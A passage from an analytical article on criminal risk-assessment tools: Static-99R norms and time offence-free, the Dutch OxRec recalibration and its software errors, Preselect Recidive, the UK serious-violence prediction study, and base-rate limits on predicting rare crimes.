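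Two other recent studies provide less evidence about reoffending rates. Lam, Goossens and Helmus (2025) found that 249 men imprisoned in Hong Kong had higher total scores than Western samples, even though they were less involved in crime generally and tended towards non-contact offences, such as taking up-skirt pictures. A local follow-up study is needed to show whether those higher scores mean more reoffending. Ahmed and Helmus (2026), in *Comparing Indian and White men charged or convicted of sexual offences*, tested how well the scale predicts violent and general reoffending, which its main norms do not cover.

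### Choosing a table in court

Under some civil commitment laws, the choice of norms can determine whether a man's estimated risk exceeds the legal threshold. Helmus explains that the standard in Washington state is "more likely than not", meaning a risk above 50%. A man with a score of 7 has a projected 20-year risk of 40.2% in the routine table and 51.1% in the high-risk table. The evaluator chooses between the tables by judging which group the man resembles. Neither figure exactly measures the legally relevant risk, because the law may cover only violent or predatory offences and may count undetected ones.

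Helmus finds it ironic that such a severe restriction of liberty depends on the least reliable information a risk scale provides. Evaluators can also choose a table that favours the side that hired them. In *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015) surveyed 109 evaluators and found that those who usually worked for the prosecution reported results differently from those who usually worked for the defence.

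Evaluators should not rely on their own judgement instead. Helmus reviews several studies in which staff adjusted the results of risk scales and made the predictions worse. In Minnesota, a committee that included a prison warden, a police officer and a treatment specialist assigned risk levels to 441 people leaving prison. The committee's levels had little or no relationship with later arrests for sexual offences, whereas scores on a different sex-offence scale, the MnSOST-3, were strongly related to them. Evaluators still need some judgement to decide which reference group fits. A state could reduce that need by tracking its own released prisoners and publishing one local table.

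### A margin of error for one man

In 2007, Hart, Michie and Cooke argued that the original Static-99 and the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) were almost useless for judging individuals, whichever norms an evaluator used. In one VRAG category, 35% of 116 offenders committed another violent act. The researchers calculated a 95% margin of error of 27% to 44% for the group, which is standard practice, and 3% to 91% for any single member. In *Authors' reply* (Hart, Michie and Cooke, 2007), they stressed that people use these instruments for life-and-death decisions. According to *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities* (Mossman, 2015), many forensic psychologists and psychiatrists found the argument persuasive, and some advised colleagues to stop reporting individual estimates.

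Both ranges come from the same formula, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

[*q* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *q* is the observed share of people who reoffended, *n* is the number of people observed, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% margin. With *q* = 0.35 and *n* = 116, the formula gives the range for the group. To get the range for an individual, Hart and colleagues kept *q* at 0.35 and set *n* to 1.

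That second step is invalid. The formula describes how far a sample's rate is likely to be from the true rate in the population it came from. A sample of one person has a rate of either 0% or 100%, never 35%. The 35% came from 116 people, and calculating as if it came from one does not make it information about that person. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, by the statisticians Peter Imrey and Philip Dawid, adds that the formula always estimates the group's rate, whatever the value of *n*.

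Hart and colleagues' own card game shows how they confuse uncertainty about an outcome with uncertainty about its probability. A player wins unless the dealer draws a diamond from a full deck, so the chance of winning is 75%. For a single deal, Hart and colleagues gave this chance a margin of error of 12% to 99%. But we know exactly what is in the deck, so the chance is certain to be 75%, even though the player can't be sure of winning.

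Hart and Cooke later used a different method, logistic regression, on 90 sex offenders. Imrey and Dawid accept the resulting margins of error as valid, but only for the average risk of everyone with a given score. The margins were wide because the sample was small, and more data would narrow them. They do not measure how much people with the same score differ.

Mossman argues that group data are useful for single decisions because the decision-maker needs a best estimate, not certainty. In his example, one of two sisters has seen 111 pennies drawn from a jar and would pay up to 17 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the next penny came from the Denver mint. She would be foolish to ignore those draws just because the next penny is a single case.

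A group's reoffending rate still leaves each member's risk uncertain. Imrey and Dawid describe two populations in which 60% of people reoffend. In the first, everyone has a 60% risk. In the second, 60% are certain to reoffend and the rest never will. In either population, if a researcher picks two people at random and follows them up, there is a 36% chance that both reoffend, a 48% chance that exactly one does and a 16% chance that neither does. Larger samples would not help if the researcher records only one yes-or-no outcome for each person. Telling the populations apart would require observing the same people repeatedly under similar conditions, which is hardly possible when the outcome is a serious crime that leads to prison.

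A score of 4 may therefore cover men with very different risks, and the norms can't be used to tell how different. Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about ‘margins of error’*, reply that hidden differences should not affect a rational decision, since an official who knows only the score has no better information. This is right when the score is all the official knows, but officials can often find out more. The STABLE-2007 weights show that extra information can separate men with the same Static-99R score by risk.

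The published margins of error also leave out uncertainty about which norms apply. For a score of 2, the margin in the routine table runs from 4.0% to 5.2% and reflects only chance variation in the routine samples. The high-risk estimate for the same score is 11.3%.

### Years without a new offence

A man's Static-99R score stays the same after release, but Hanson and colleagues report that his risk of sexual reoffending falls by about half for every five years he spends in the community without a new sexual offence. In the Michigan data, 4.9% of registrants reoffended in the first five years, and 2.2% of the rest reoffended in the next five. After 15 years, the remaining risk was about 1%.

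The published norms show the same pattern. If *F*(*t*) is the share of men who have reoffended by year *t*, the risk between years five and ten for a man with no new offence in the first five is:

(*F*(10) − *F*(5)) / (1 − *F*(5))

In the routine table, a man with a score of 6 has a 17.6% risk of reoffending over five years and 25.0% over ten. If he does not reoffend in the first five years, his risk in the next five is therefore 7.4/82.4, or about 9%. A man with a score of 4, whom the scale puts in a lower risk level, has about the same risk in his first five years.

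Part of the fall could happen without anyone changing, because the riskiest men tend to reoffend first and leave the group. This effect is small when few men reoffend. Suppose half of a group have a 16% risk of reoffending in every five-year period and the other half have a 2% risk. The group's rate would be 9% in the first period, and 8.5% in the second among the men who had not yet reoffended. Unless the risk is concentrated in very few men, most of the fall probably reflects real change, such as ageing or a more settled life.

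Evaluators can adjust for time without a new sexual offence using a free calculator, which works with any scale that gives a reoffending rate. It excludes time in custody. A new conviction for a non-sexual offence raises the estimate but does not cancel the benefit of the earlier years. Helmus and colleagues estimate that such a conviction sets a person back 3.3 years.

When Hanson and colleagues applied this method to the 35,106 Michigan registrants living in the community, they estimated that between 47% and 57% had a remaining lifetime risk below 2%, about the same as men in the general population. The lower figure assumes that every registrant had a later non-sexual conviction, and the higher one that none did. Most registrants had no Static-99R score, so the researchers assumed that their initial risks matched the norms. If the norms are too high for Michigan, the true share of low-risk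 registrants would be larger. All three researchers were expert witnesses for people challenging the register in court.

Few US states consider offence-free time. In 2024, the Oregon Court of Appeals ruled that state law required officials to assess a registrant's present risk, and it struck down rules that stopped them from considering offence-free time. The legislature changed the law in 2025, and under the parole board's new rules, agencies must assess risk as it was at release. Under a rule like this, a man with a score of 6 would keep a classification based on a ten-year risk of 25% even after ten years without a new sexual offence, when his risk over the next ten would be about 8% according to the routine norms.

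## OxRec in the Netherlands: Swedish prison data applied to Dutch probation

The Dutch probation service uses Static-99R about 1,500 times a year, for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. Until February 2026 it also used a much broader instrument, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OxRec), in all its advisory work. Researchers at the University of Oxford had estimated OxRec's weights from Swedish prisoners' records, and nobody re-estimated them for Dutch suspects and offenders. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate, also found that the probation service's software had never calculated OxRec scores correctly.

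### How a score reached the court

Prosecutors, courts and prisons ask the probation service for advice about suspects and convicted people. A probation worker interviews the person and fills in a questionnaire on nine areas of life, including housing, money and addiction. The worker then recommends conditions that might prevent a new offence, such as treatment or a ban on visiting certain places. The advice can affect the sentence a prosecutor asks for, and a judge can consider it when deciding on prison or early release.

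From 2018, OxRec was a compulsory part of this work. It used 13 attributes, including age, sex, previous violence, education, income, drug misuse and a neighbourhood score. It estimated the chance of any new offence and of a violent one, within one year and within two. For general reoffending, a risk below 30% counted as low, 30% to 50% as medium and above 50% as high. For violent reoffending, the cut-offs were 10% and 30%. In 2023 and 2024, workers used it more than 43,500 times a year.

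The probation service had good reason to want a check on gut feeling. Probation workers seldom find out whether the people they assess reoffend, so they get little chance to learn from their mistakes. OxRec was also free, its formulas were public, and it took 10 to 15 minutes to complete.

Workers could depart from the score if they gave reasons. Their final judgement matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases, but that doesn't show how often the score changed a worker's mind, because a worker and a formula using the same criminal record will often agree anyway. Other evidence suggests that the score had some influence. The software displayed it immediately before asking for the worker's judgement and copied it into the report. In a training podcast, workers heard that their own judgement was about as reliable as a coin toss. The inspectorate interviewed five workers. Some said that OxRec counted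 as much as their own estimate, or sometimes settled a doubtful case, while others stressed that they still had to justify their conclusion in full. Researchers at VU Amsterdam found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal history influenced the final judgement most, though they did not consider the score decisive.

The inspectorate also found references to OxRec in 97 published court rulings. Dutch courts publish only some of their rulings, so the true number is probably higher. A reference doesn't show that the score affected the sentence.

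### Recalibration for Dutch offenders

OxRec's weights came from data on 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. Before adopting the tool, the Dutch probation service asked its developers to test it on Dutch data. In *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019) followed two groups for two years: 9,072 people released from Dutch prisons and 6,329 people on probation. All were assessed in 2011 or 2012.

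The original formulas predicted far more reoffending than occurred, because base rates were lower in the Netherlands, especially among people on probation. Fazel and colleagues therefore recalibrated the tool. Each of its formulas has this form:

risk = 1 − *S*ᵐ, where *m* = exp(*k* × *L*)

*L* is the sum of the person's weights. *S* is the share of people with *L* = 0 who have no new conviction by the end of the outcome window. If *m* is 2, the person reoffends at twice the rate of someone with *L* = 0. The factor *k* stretches or shrinks all the weights together, and in the Swedish original it is 1. These are the published values for any new offence within two years:

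| | Observed base rate | *S* | *k* | Risk if *L* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish prisoners | 59% | 0.286 | 1 | 71% |
| Dutch prisoners | 44% | 0.445 | 0.86 | 56% |
| Dutch people on probation | 28% | 0.561 | 0.77 | 44% |

Recalibration changed only *S* and *k*, which brought the predicted number of reoffenders into line with the observed number in each group. But multiplying every weight by 0.86 assumes that drug misuse, unemployment and youth all mattered 14% less among Dutch prisoners than among Swedish ones. If unemployment mattered much less in the Netherlands and drug misuse mattered more, only retraining would have corrected the weights. As in the Chicago example, recalibration did not change anyone's rank within a group, so the AUC stayed the same.

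The AUC fell from 0.75 in Sweden to 0.68 in the Netherlands, about the same as for COMPAS in Broward County. Fazel and colleagues point out that some rival tools lost more accuracy in field tests. The HCR-20, a common checklist for violence, reached only 0.60 in Belgian forensic psychiatry. Among Dutch prisoners, 60% of those given a risk above 50% by the recalibrated formula reoffended within two years, compared with 19% of those given a risk below 30%. This difference is useful for deciding how closely to supervise someone. The high-risk band for violence was much less useful, because it contained only 12% of the prisoners who went on to commit a violent offence.

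A later English study shows how much base rates can differ between countries even when the tool still ranks people by risk reasonably well. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, found an AUC of 0.71 among 1,770 people. Within two years, 43% had reoffended violently, compared with 16% of the Dutch prisoners. Differences in how the two countries record reoffending may explain part of that gap, but a probability estimated in one country would have been badly wrong in the other.

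### Different people and different definitions

The Dutch test covered people with convictions, but the probation service also used OxRec on suspects who had not been convicted. Neither the Swedish nor the Dutch data can show how well OxRec works for these suspects. Some of them are innocent, and in their case the attribute "violent offence" records only an accusation.

The inspectorate also found that 11 of the 13 attributes were defined differently in the Dutch version. In Sweden, a person counted as employed if they were paid for at least four hours of work a month. The Dutch version also counted voluntary work and caring for children. A Dutch probation worker would therefore record a parent without paid work who was at home with a toddler as employed, although the weight for employment was based on a definition that treated such a parent as unemployed.

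Similar percentages can hide such differences. The Swedish data recorded a diagnosed alcohol disorder for 22% of prisoners, and the Dutch data recorded "drinking a lot" for 21%, but these could be quite different groups of people. Fazel and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions may have reduced accuracy, and expected that more precise ones might improve it in practice.

Their plan had allowed them to re-estimate each weight, but they decided against it because the recalibrated predictions matched the observed rates well enough and the aim was to test OxRec, not to build a new tool. They also warned that recalibration would not be enough if the attributes had very different effects in the new population. The inspectorate argues that the probation service should have had the model retrained, either during the Dutch test or later, using the data it had collected since 2018. This seems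 right, since the test alone included 15,401 people, so lack of data was not much of an obstacle, and some of the Chicago weights changed substantially even between cohorts from the same city.

### Thirty per cent of a migration background

The original OxRec included migration background. The probation service left it out because treating people differently by ethnicity would violate the Dutch constitution. But the developers kept the other weights unchanged, and the formula gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one.

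No individual has 30.75% of a migration background. In the published formula for general reoffending, the weight is −0.1275, which means that a migration background slightly lowered the predicted risk. Everyone in the Netherlands therefore got −0.039. For a released prisoner whose other weights add up to zero, the two-year risks are:

| | Risk of any new offence |
|---|---|
| With a migration background, full weight | 51.6% |
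| Without a migration background, no weight | 55.5% |
| Everyone, average weight | 54.3% |

The average is right for the group if 30.75% of its members have a migration background, but it differs from what the original weights would give each person. It is 2.7 percentage points too high for one person and 1.2 points too low for the other. Everyone gets the same number, so the new Dutch value of *S* absorbs it, as Fazel and colleagues note. In effect, the model no longer uses migration background, but its other weights still come from a model that did.

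The errors are small here because the weight is small. By contrast, being a woman has a weight of −1.364 in the formula for violent reoffending. If the software had replaced each person's sex with the average for a prison population that was 7% female, a woman with a risk of about 8% would have received a score of about 20%, while men's scores would hardly have changed. This did not happen, because the probation service recorded sex, but it shows that substituting an average can give one person a seriously wrong score even when it is harmless for estimating a total.

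Leaving out migration background can still be the right decision. A court may not want to treat two people differently because of where their parents were born, even if doing so would lower one person's score. Retraining the model without migration background would have let the remaining weights adjust to its absence. Those weights might then have picked up some of its effect, so retraining would not have guaranteed equal treatment.

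### Severe mental illness

The Dutch records had no information on severe mental illness, such as psychosis, and probation workers could not enter it, so the formula treated everyone as if they had no such illness.

In Sweden, only 3% of prisoners had such an illness. Setting it to absent is therefore correct for almost everyone, but the few people who have one always get scores that are too low by the model's own standard. Suppose the illness adds 0.3 to the total (an invented figure). A released prisoner whose other weights add up to zero would then have a 27% risk of violent reoffending if the illness were counted, and 22% if it were not. Fazel and colleagues list the attribute as missing only from the formulas for violence, so the general score may not have been affected.

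A worker who knew about this could have allowed for it in the final judgement. But the inspectorate found that workers could not see the weights and that their training taught them too little about how OxRec worked to recognize when it was less reliable.

### Swapped formulas

The inspectorate compared the probation service's program code with the published formulas and found three faults, all present since 2018:

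- The software used the formula for prisoners on people who had not been in prison, and the other way round.
- It classified people who had spent less than six months in prison as non-prisoners.
- For general reoffending, it used a weight of 0.512 for drug misuse instead of 0.571, which made the scores of people who misused drugs too low.

The swap was the most damaging error. For example, one man might be leaving prison after a year and another might be on probation, with each man's weights adding up to zero before the adjustment for migration background. The correct formulas give the first man a 54% risk of any new offence within two years, which is high, and the second a 43% risk, which is medium. The software reversed these figures, so it rated the first man medium and the second high. For violence, the correct risks are 22% and 18%, which are both medium, so the swap changes neither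 man's category.

The swap also cancelled out the second fault. People with short prison terms were wrongly classified as non-prisoners, but the software used the prisoner formula for non-prisoners, so they got the right formula by accident.

To estimate the combined effect, the inspectorate generated every possible combination of OxRec's inputs, more than 2.9 million in total. It calculated the risk for each one twice, first with the published Dutch formulas and then as the probation service had done it, including the faults and the treatment of the two missing attributes. The predicted risk was never exactly right. For general reoffending it was too low in 75% of the combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and too high in the rest, by an average of 6.2. Some errors exceeded 15 points. For violence, the average error was only about one point. The effect on the risk categories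 was:

| Category from the probation service's software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

About 21% of the combinations ended up in the wrong category for general reoffending and 6% for violence. In about two-thirds of these errors, the assigned category was too low.

The simulation counted a very rare profile as heavily as a common one, so these are percentages of combinations, not of people. *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), the inspectorate's press release, nevertheless describes the result as an incorrect risk in about a quarter of the probation service's recommendations, a share the simulation cannot show.

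The direction of the errors may also have been different among real people than in the simulation. In the 2011–12 data, 41% of people were on probation, and the swap would have made their scores too high. Another 45% had spent less than six months in prison and would have got the right formula. Only about 13% had spent longer in prison, and the swap would have made their scores too low. If the probation service's recent clients were similar, the swap raised about three times as many scores as it lowered. The simulation probably included a far larger share of long prison terms, since three of OxRec's four categories for time in prison are for six months or more. The drug weight and the missing attributes complicate this comparison, but the finding that OxRec mostly underestimated risk should not be taken as a finding about the people it assessed.

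A "correct" category here is one that matched the published formula, whether or not the formula predicted the person's behaviour accurately. The inspectorate did not compare scores with later convictions, so nobody knows how well OxRec predicted reoffending while it was in use.

A basic software test, such as entering one prisoner's details and checking the result by hand, should have caught the swap. Routine monitoring might have caught it too. According to EenVandaag's *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (2026), nearly half of former prisoners are now back in contact with the justice system within two years, compared with about 34% of people after community service or probation supervision. Comparing predicted and actual rates in each group would probably have shown that the scores erred in opposite directions. The probation service had no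 schedule for such checks.

### Neighbourhood and income

The dispute over discrimination continued after migration background was removed. In 2020, the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that OxRec's neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain neighbourhoods. The probation service replied that OxRec had no question about ethnicity, and the minister responsible said the score reflected socio-economic status. Neither reply answers the objection, since a neighbourhood score can measure poverty and still disadvantage one ethnic group more than others.

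The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards both neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. Under its guidelines, an agency may use them only if, among other conditions, they substantially improve the predictions and no reasonable alternative exists. The probation service had offered reassurance that the neighbourhood score changed the predicted risk by only 0% to 2% on average, but the inspectorate took this as a sign that the score probably added too little to be justified. Nobody had tested OxRec's accuracy without either attribute, and the inspectorate concluded that the tool's current use was prohibited.

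The government has not accepted that conclusion. In Coenradie and Van Bruggen's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), written answers to parliament, the state secretary for justice agreed that ignoring such factors could make risk estimates less realistic. She said the probation service would remove them only if they led to unjustified distinctions, and that it was still investigating whether they did. Retraining OxRec with and without the two attributes would show how much they affect its accuracy.

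### The pause

The inspectorate told the boards of the three probation organisations about its first findings in July 2025. The organisations corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. In Struijs and Van Bruggen's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), the state secretary explained that an earlier pause had not been considered responsible, because it affected the daily work of many staff and it took time to prepare new working arrangements that would maintain the quality of the advice.

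During the pause, probation workers estimate the risk of reoffending from the questionnaire and their own judgement, and a colleague checks the result. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) gives the probation service's defence that OxRec was never decisive and served only as a "mirror" for the worker's own judgement. The service has accepted all the recommendations and wants to bring OxRec back after fixing it, because it believes the tool makes advice more efficient and consistent. It still uses Static-99R because the inspectorate found no faults in that software.

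Arno Rutte, then state secretary, expressed regret about the wrong categories and said it was impossible to establish afterwards whether they had led to different advice, let alone different sentences, because nobody can reconstruct a worker's judgement. His successor told parliament that there were no known cases in which an algorithm had demonstrably led to a heavier punishment, which is weak reassurance if nobody can trace the effects. The ministry's briefing, *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), says that probation advice influences decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial.

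Rutte is right that no one can rerun a worker's judgement. But if the probation service kept the inputs, it could recalculate the scores of the people it assessed and count how many were placed in too high or too low a category. It could also check whether workers' judgements tended to follow the wrong scores. These checks wouldn't prove what happened in a particular case, but they would give better evidence of the harm than a simulation of 2.9 million hypothetical people.

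The government promised parliament an update on OxRec in autumn 2026. In September it sent a letter about the national reoffending monitor, which researchers revise every two years and now covers 2012 to 2022 (1848.nl, *Tweejaarlijkse Recidivemonitor*, 2026). It is unclear whether the OxRec update has followed or whether the tool is back in use. Lawyers also disagree about whether a regression formula like OxRec counts as AI under EU law, which Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues discuss in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*

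### Preselect Recidive

Another Dutch instrument, Preselect Recidive, estimates the risk of reoffending for young people whom the police question as suspects. It uses police data such as a young person's earlier contacts, offences, age and sex, and how often the police have registered their housemates as suspects. Police, prosecutors and youth agencies use the result to help decide whether a fuller assessment is needed. In January 2025, the news site Follow the Money called it an unreliable algorithm that labels young people as future criminals.

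The government defended the tool in the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025). The University of Amsterdam developed it in 2013 on Dutch data, so its weights did not come from another country, as OxRec's did, but it had aged. A 2023 validation study found that it predicted somewhat less well than before, though still better than professionals without it. The ministry aims to validate such tools about every five years. This review began in 2019, but data problems delayed it by four years.

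The letter also acknowledged that some local authorities or police units had used the scores for purposes other than the intended one, and said the police had taken steps to stop this. The ministry kept the existing version in use while researchers revised the statistical model and re-examined attributes that might lead to discrimination, including sex and the housemates' records. It planned to introduce the new version by the end of 2025.

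## The UK homicide prediction project and the problem of rare crimes

OxRec predicts new convictions, which are fairly common among released prisoners. Homicide is far rarer, even among people with a criminal record, so it is much harder to predict usefully. A model can flag people whose risk is several times the average, and nearly all of them will still not go on to kill anyone.

In April 2025, the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about a British project to predict who would kill. The Ministry of Justice first called it the Homicide Prediction Project and later "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment", according to Computing's *Government’s 'murder prediction' tool is based on ‘racist’ data*.

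### What the ministry was doing

The Prime Minister's office commissioned the project, according to the Ministry of Justice's released *Full Risk Assessment*. Probation staff in England and Wales already use a score for serious violence, and the ministry wanted to know whether newer methods or more data would improve it. Officials told Statewatch in the ministry's reply, *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023), that the work was "for research purposes only" and would not affect anyone's path through the justice system. They planned to study people who had a conviction before 2015 and a full OASys assessment, using probation, prison and national police records as well as data from Greater Manchester Police.

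Statewatch read the documents very differently. The agreement with Greater Manchester Police covered data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including suspects, victims, witnesses and missing people. Officials expected "health markers", such as data on mental health, addiction and self-harm, to have "significant predictive power". Statewatch called the project "chilling and dystopian", said it would reinforce bias against racialised and low-income communities, and demanded that the ministry stop it. It also doubted that the work was only research. Desmarais points out in *Can governments stop killings before they happen?* that the ministry promised in its data protection assessment that a final report would consider future operational use.

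The ministry published that report, *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025), in December 2025. It covers 274,811 people, all with convictions. Greater Manchester and West Midlands Police supplied data on about 23,000 to 24,000 of them (between 8% and 9%), far fewer than the ministry had expected, mainly because the forces have to delete old records. It is still unclear whether Greater Manchester Police handed over records on anyone without a conviction. Some of the categories in the agreement may simply reflect that a convicted person can also be a victim or a witness.

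The ministry was therefore right that its model covered only convicted people, but the model also used police data that included dropped charges and incidents that never led to a charge.

The project also predicted much more than killings. The Ministry of Justice's *Target variable definition* counts 58 offences as "homicide", including grievous bodily harm with or without intent, arson that endangers life, and possession of a firearm with intent to endanger life. England and Wales have about 600 homicides a year. Setchi and colleagues use almost the same definition for what they call "serious violence", and estimate that courts there convict people of more than 4,600 such offences a year.

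### What the models could predict

Even with this broad definition and a nine-year outcome window, only 4.2% of the cohort had a new conviction for serious violence. The rate was 4.5% for men and 1.9% for women. Setchi and colleagues chose the long window, from 2015 to the start of 2024, partly to make the outcome less rare.

The researchers started with more than 1,500 variables and compared logistic regression with two methods based on decision trees. They preferred the Explainable Boosting Machine, which adds up a separate curve for each attribute so that staff can see what each one contributes. For men, it scored 0.139 on a measure suited to rare outcomes, compared with 0.045 for guessing. Logistic regression scored 0.137, so the choice of method made very little difference.

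On new data, 18% of the men the model flagged were convicted of serious violence within the nine years. The published figures imply that the model would flag about 40 of every 1,000 men, and that seven or eight of those 40 would be convicted. It would miss more than 35 others who would also be convicted.

The results for women are harder to interpret. The report gives a rate of 4.5% among flagged women and 3.7% among the rest, which is impossible if the rate among all women was 1.9%. At least one of these figures must be wrong or describe a different group.

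Adding local police data did not measurably improve the predictions. The health attributes were also weak predictors, and none was among the 100 best for men. Violence in prison was much more informative. Men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff were four times as likely as the average person in the cohort to commit serious violence later.

Setchi and colleagues found similar false positive rates across ethnic groups after controlling for differences in base rates and attributes. This does not show whether the rates differed without those controls, which was the question in the dispute over COMPAS. Statewatch cites earlier official research that found OASys scores were less accurate for Black people and people of mixed ethnicity than for white people.

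The project produced a report, not a working tool. Setchi and colleagues write that nobody can predict serious violence "with any high certainty", and that the study has no immediate effect on operations. But they recommend adding prison behaviour to future probation scores and suggest police forces could build their own predictors for people with convictions. So the model was research, as the ministry said, but Statewatch had good reason to expect the findings to shape tools that officials use on individuals.

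### Why rare outcomes produce so many false alarms

Bayes' rule shows how the base rate limits what a flag can mean. Suppose that a share *p* of a group will have the outcome. An instrument flags a share *s* of those people and a share *q* of everyone else. Correct flags then make up *sp* of the whole group and mistaken flags make up *q*(1 − *p*), so

PPV = *sp* / (*sp* + *q*(1 − *p*))

Dividing the correct flags by the mistaken ones gives a simpler version:

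PPV/(1 − PPV) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *s*/*q*

The last term, *s*/*q*, is the likelihood ratio.

In a group of 10,000 people with a base rate of 3%, 300 will have the outcome. If an instrument flags 40% of those 300 people and 10% of the other 9,700, its likelihood ratio is 4. It flags 120 people correctly and 970 mistakenly, for a PPV of 11%. Flagged people are nearly four times as likely to have the outcome as the group as a whole, but about eight of every nine will not have it.

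Suppose that one person in 5,000 will kill someone, and that an instrument has a likelihood ratio of 50, far higher than existing tools achieve. Among a million people, 200 will kill. If the instrument flags half of them and 1% of everyone else, it produces 100 correct flags and 9,998 mistaken ones, a PPV of about 1%.

For men in the ministry's study, the base rate was 4.5% and the PPV was 18%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 4.7. The nine-year outcome window makes the PPV higher than it would be in practice, because the ministry's existing score for serious reoffending covers only two years. If the risk were spread evenly over the nine years, about 1% of the men would have had a conviction in the first two, and a flag with the same likelihood ratio would be right about 5% of the time.

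### The likelihood ratio wall

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, applies this argument to US courts, which use risk scores on more than a million defendants a year when deciding whom to release before trial. In most places, between 2% and 5% of released defendants have a new arrest for a violent felony before their case ends. Rearranging the formula gives the likelihood ratio that an instrument needs in order to reach a chosen PPV:

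*s*/*q* ≥ PPV/(1 − PPV) × (1 − *p*)/*p*

| Base rate | Ratio needed for a 25% PPV | Ratio needed for a 50% PPV | Ratio needed for a 75% PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 5% | 6 | 19 | 57 |
| 3% | 11 | 32 | 97 |
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 147 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 297 |

Pollanen estimates that current tools have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6. At a 3% base rate, a tool would need a ratio of 32 for half of its flags to be correct. The same calculation applies to human judgement, so it gives no reason to think a judge would do better without a score.

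The algebra is certain, but Pollanen has little evidence that the ratio lies between 2 and 6. Most validation studies report only an AUC, which does not determine the ratio at a particular cut-off. The one direct calculation uses 4,743 people from the Broward County COMPAS data. COMPAS flagged 39.6% of those with a new violent arrest and 9.2% of the others, a ratio of 4.3. With a base rate of 17.3%, this gives a PPV of 47%. Pollanen projects that the PPV would fall to 12% at a base rate of 3%.

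Even the 47% may be too high. Lin and colleagues used a base rate of 11% for violence among defendants from the same county, and at that rate a ratio of 4.3 gives a PPV of only 35%. The ministry's study supports Pollanen's range better, because its ratio of 4.7 comes from a much larger group and a newer model.

The projection also assumes that COMPAS would have the same ratio for a narrower outcome, but the ratio could differ. Some attributes, such as convictions for gun crime, may predict killings much better than they predict fights, and others may predict killings less well. An agency would have to measure the ratio for the outcome it wants to predict, which is difficult when that outcome is rare.

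#### Recalibration and stricter cut-offs

Pollanen proves that recalibration cannot raise the likelihood ratio. It keeps people in the same order, so a matching cut-off flags the same people. Recalibration is still useful, because telling a judge that a defendant has a 11% risk, if that is accurate, is much better than telling the judge 40%. The lower figure is a problem only for someone who wants to treat the flag as near-certain.

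A stricter cut-off can raise the ratio, but it misses more cases. Suppose that an instrument has an AUC of 0.70, and that scores follow bell curves of equal width among people with and without the outcome. At a 3% base rate:

| | Flag the top 5% | Flag the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| PPV | 10% | 15% |
| Share of future cases caught | 17% | 5% |

This instrument would reach a ratio of 32 only with a cut-off so high that it caught about one in 50,000 future cases. Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, and a small group with an unusual record might have a very high risk. But if an agency flagged only such a group, most violence would come from people it had not flagged.

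#### People not released

Courts can observe new arrests only among the people they release. If judges detain the most dangerous defendants, the base rate among all defendants could be higher than the observed one. A higher base rate lowers the ratio that a tool needs, so Pollanen is wrong to say that this makes the analysis conservative. A better defence is that only a very large correction would change the conclusion, since doubling the base rate from 3% to 6% still leaves a required ratio of about 16. Pollanen also cites a study that used the near-random assignment of cases to judges and found that releasing defendants on the margin of detention raised violent crime by only about half a percentage point.

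### Number needed to detain

In medicine, the "number needed to treat" is the number of patients who must take a drug for one to benefit. Pollanen proposes a similar "number needed to detain", which is 1/PPV. With a likelihood ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3%, a court would have to detain about nine flagged people to prevent one from committing a violent offence.

The measure is easy to understand, but it assumes that detention always prevents the offence and never makes someone more likely to offend later. It also ignores how long people would spend in custody. For men in the ministry's study, the number is between five and six, which seems better than nine. But preventing all those offences could mean detaining the men for nine years, which nobody in the ministry proposed. A court comparing two instruments would need to count the months in custody for each offence prevented.

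Pollanen also wants reports that label a defendant a high risk for violence to include a warning to the judge that the label does not mean the defendant will be violent and is right about one time in nine, well below "more likely than not". Pollanen argues that courts should not rely on a high-risk label for a confident decision to detain someone if the PPV is below 20%, and that agencies should publish the likelihood ratio and PPV separately for each demographic group.

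This would be more useful than the warnings Wisconsin's Supreme Court required for COMPAS, because those warnings did not give judges an error rate. However, the figures in Pollanen's example assume a ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3%. A court that printed them without checking its own data would repeat the mistake of using another population's rates. The label might also lead judges to ignore a flag that nearly quadruples someone's estimated risk.

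### How heavier policing could weaken a flag

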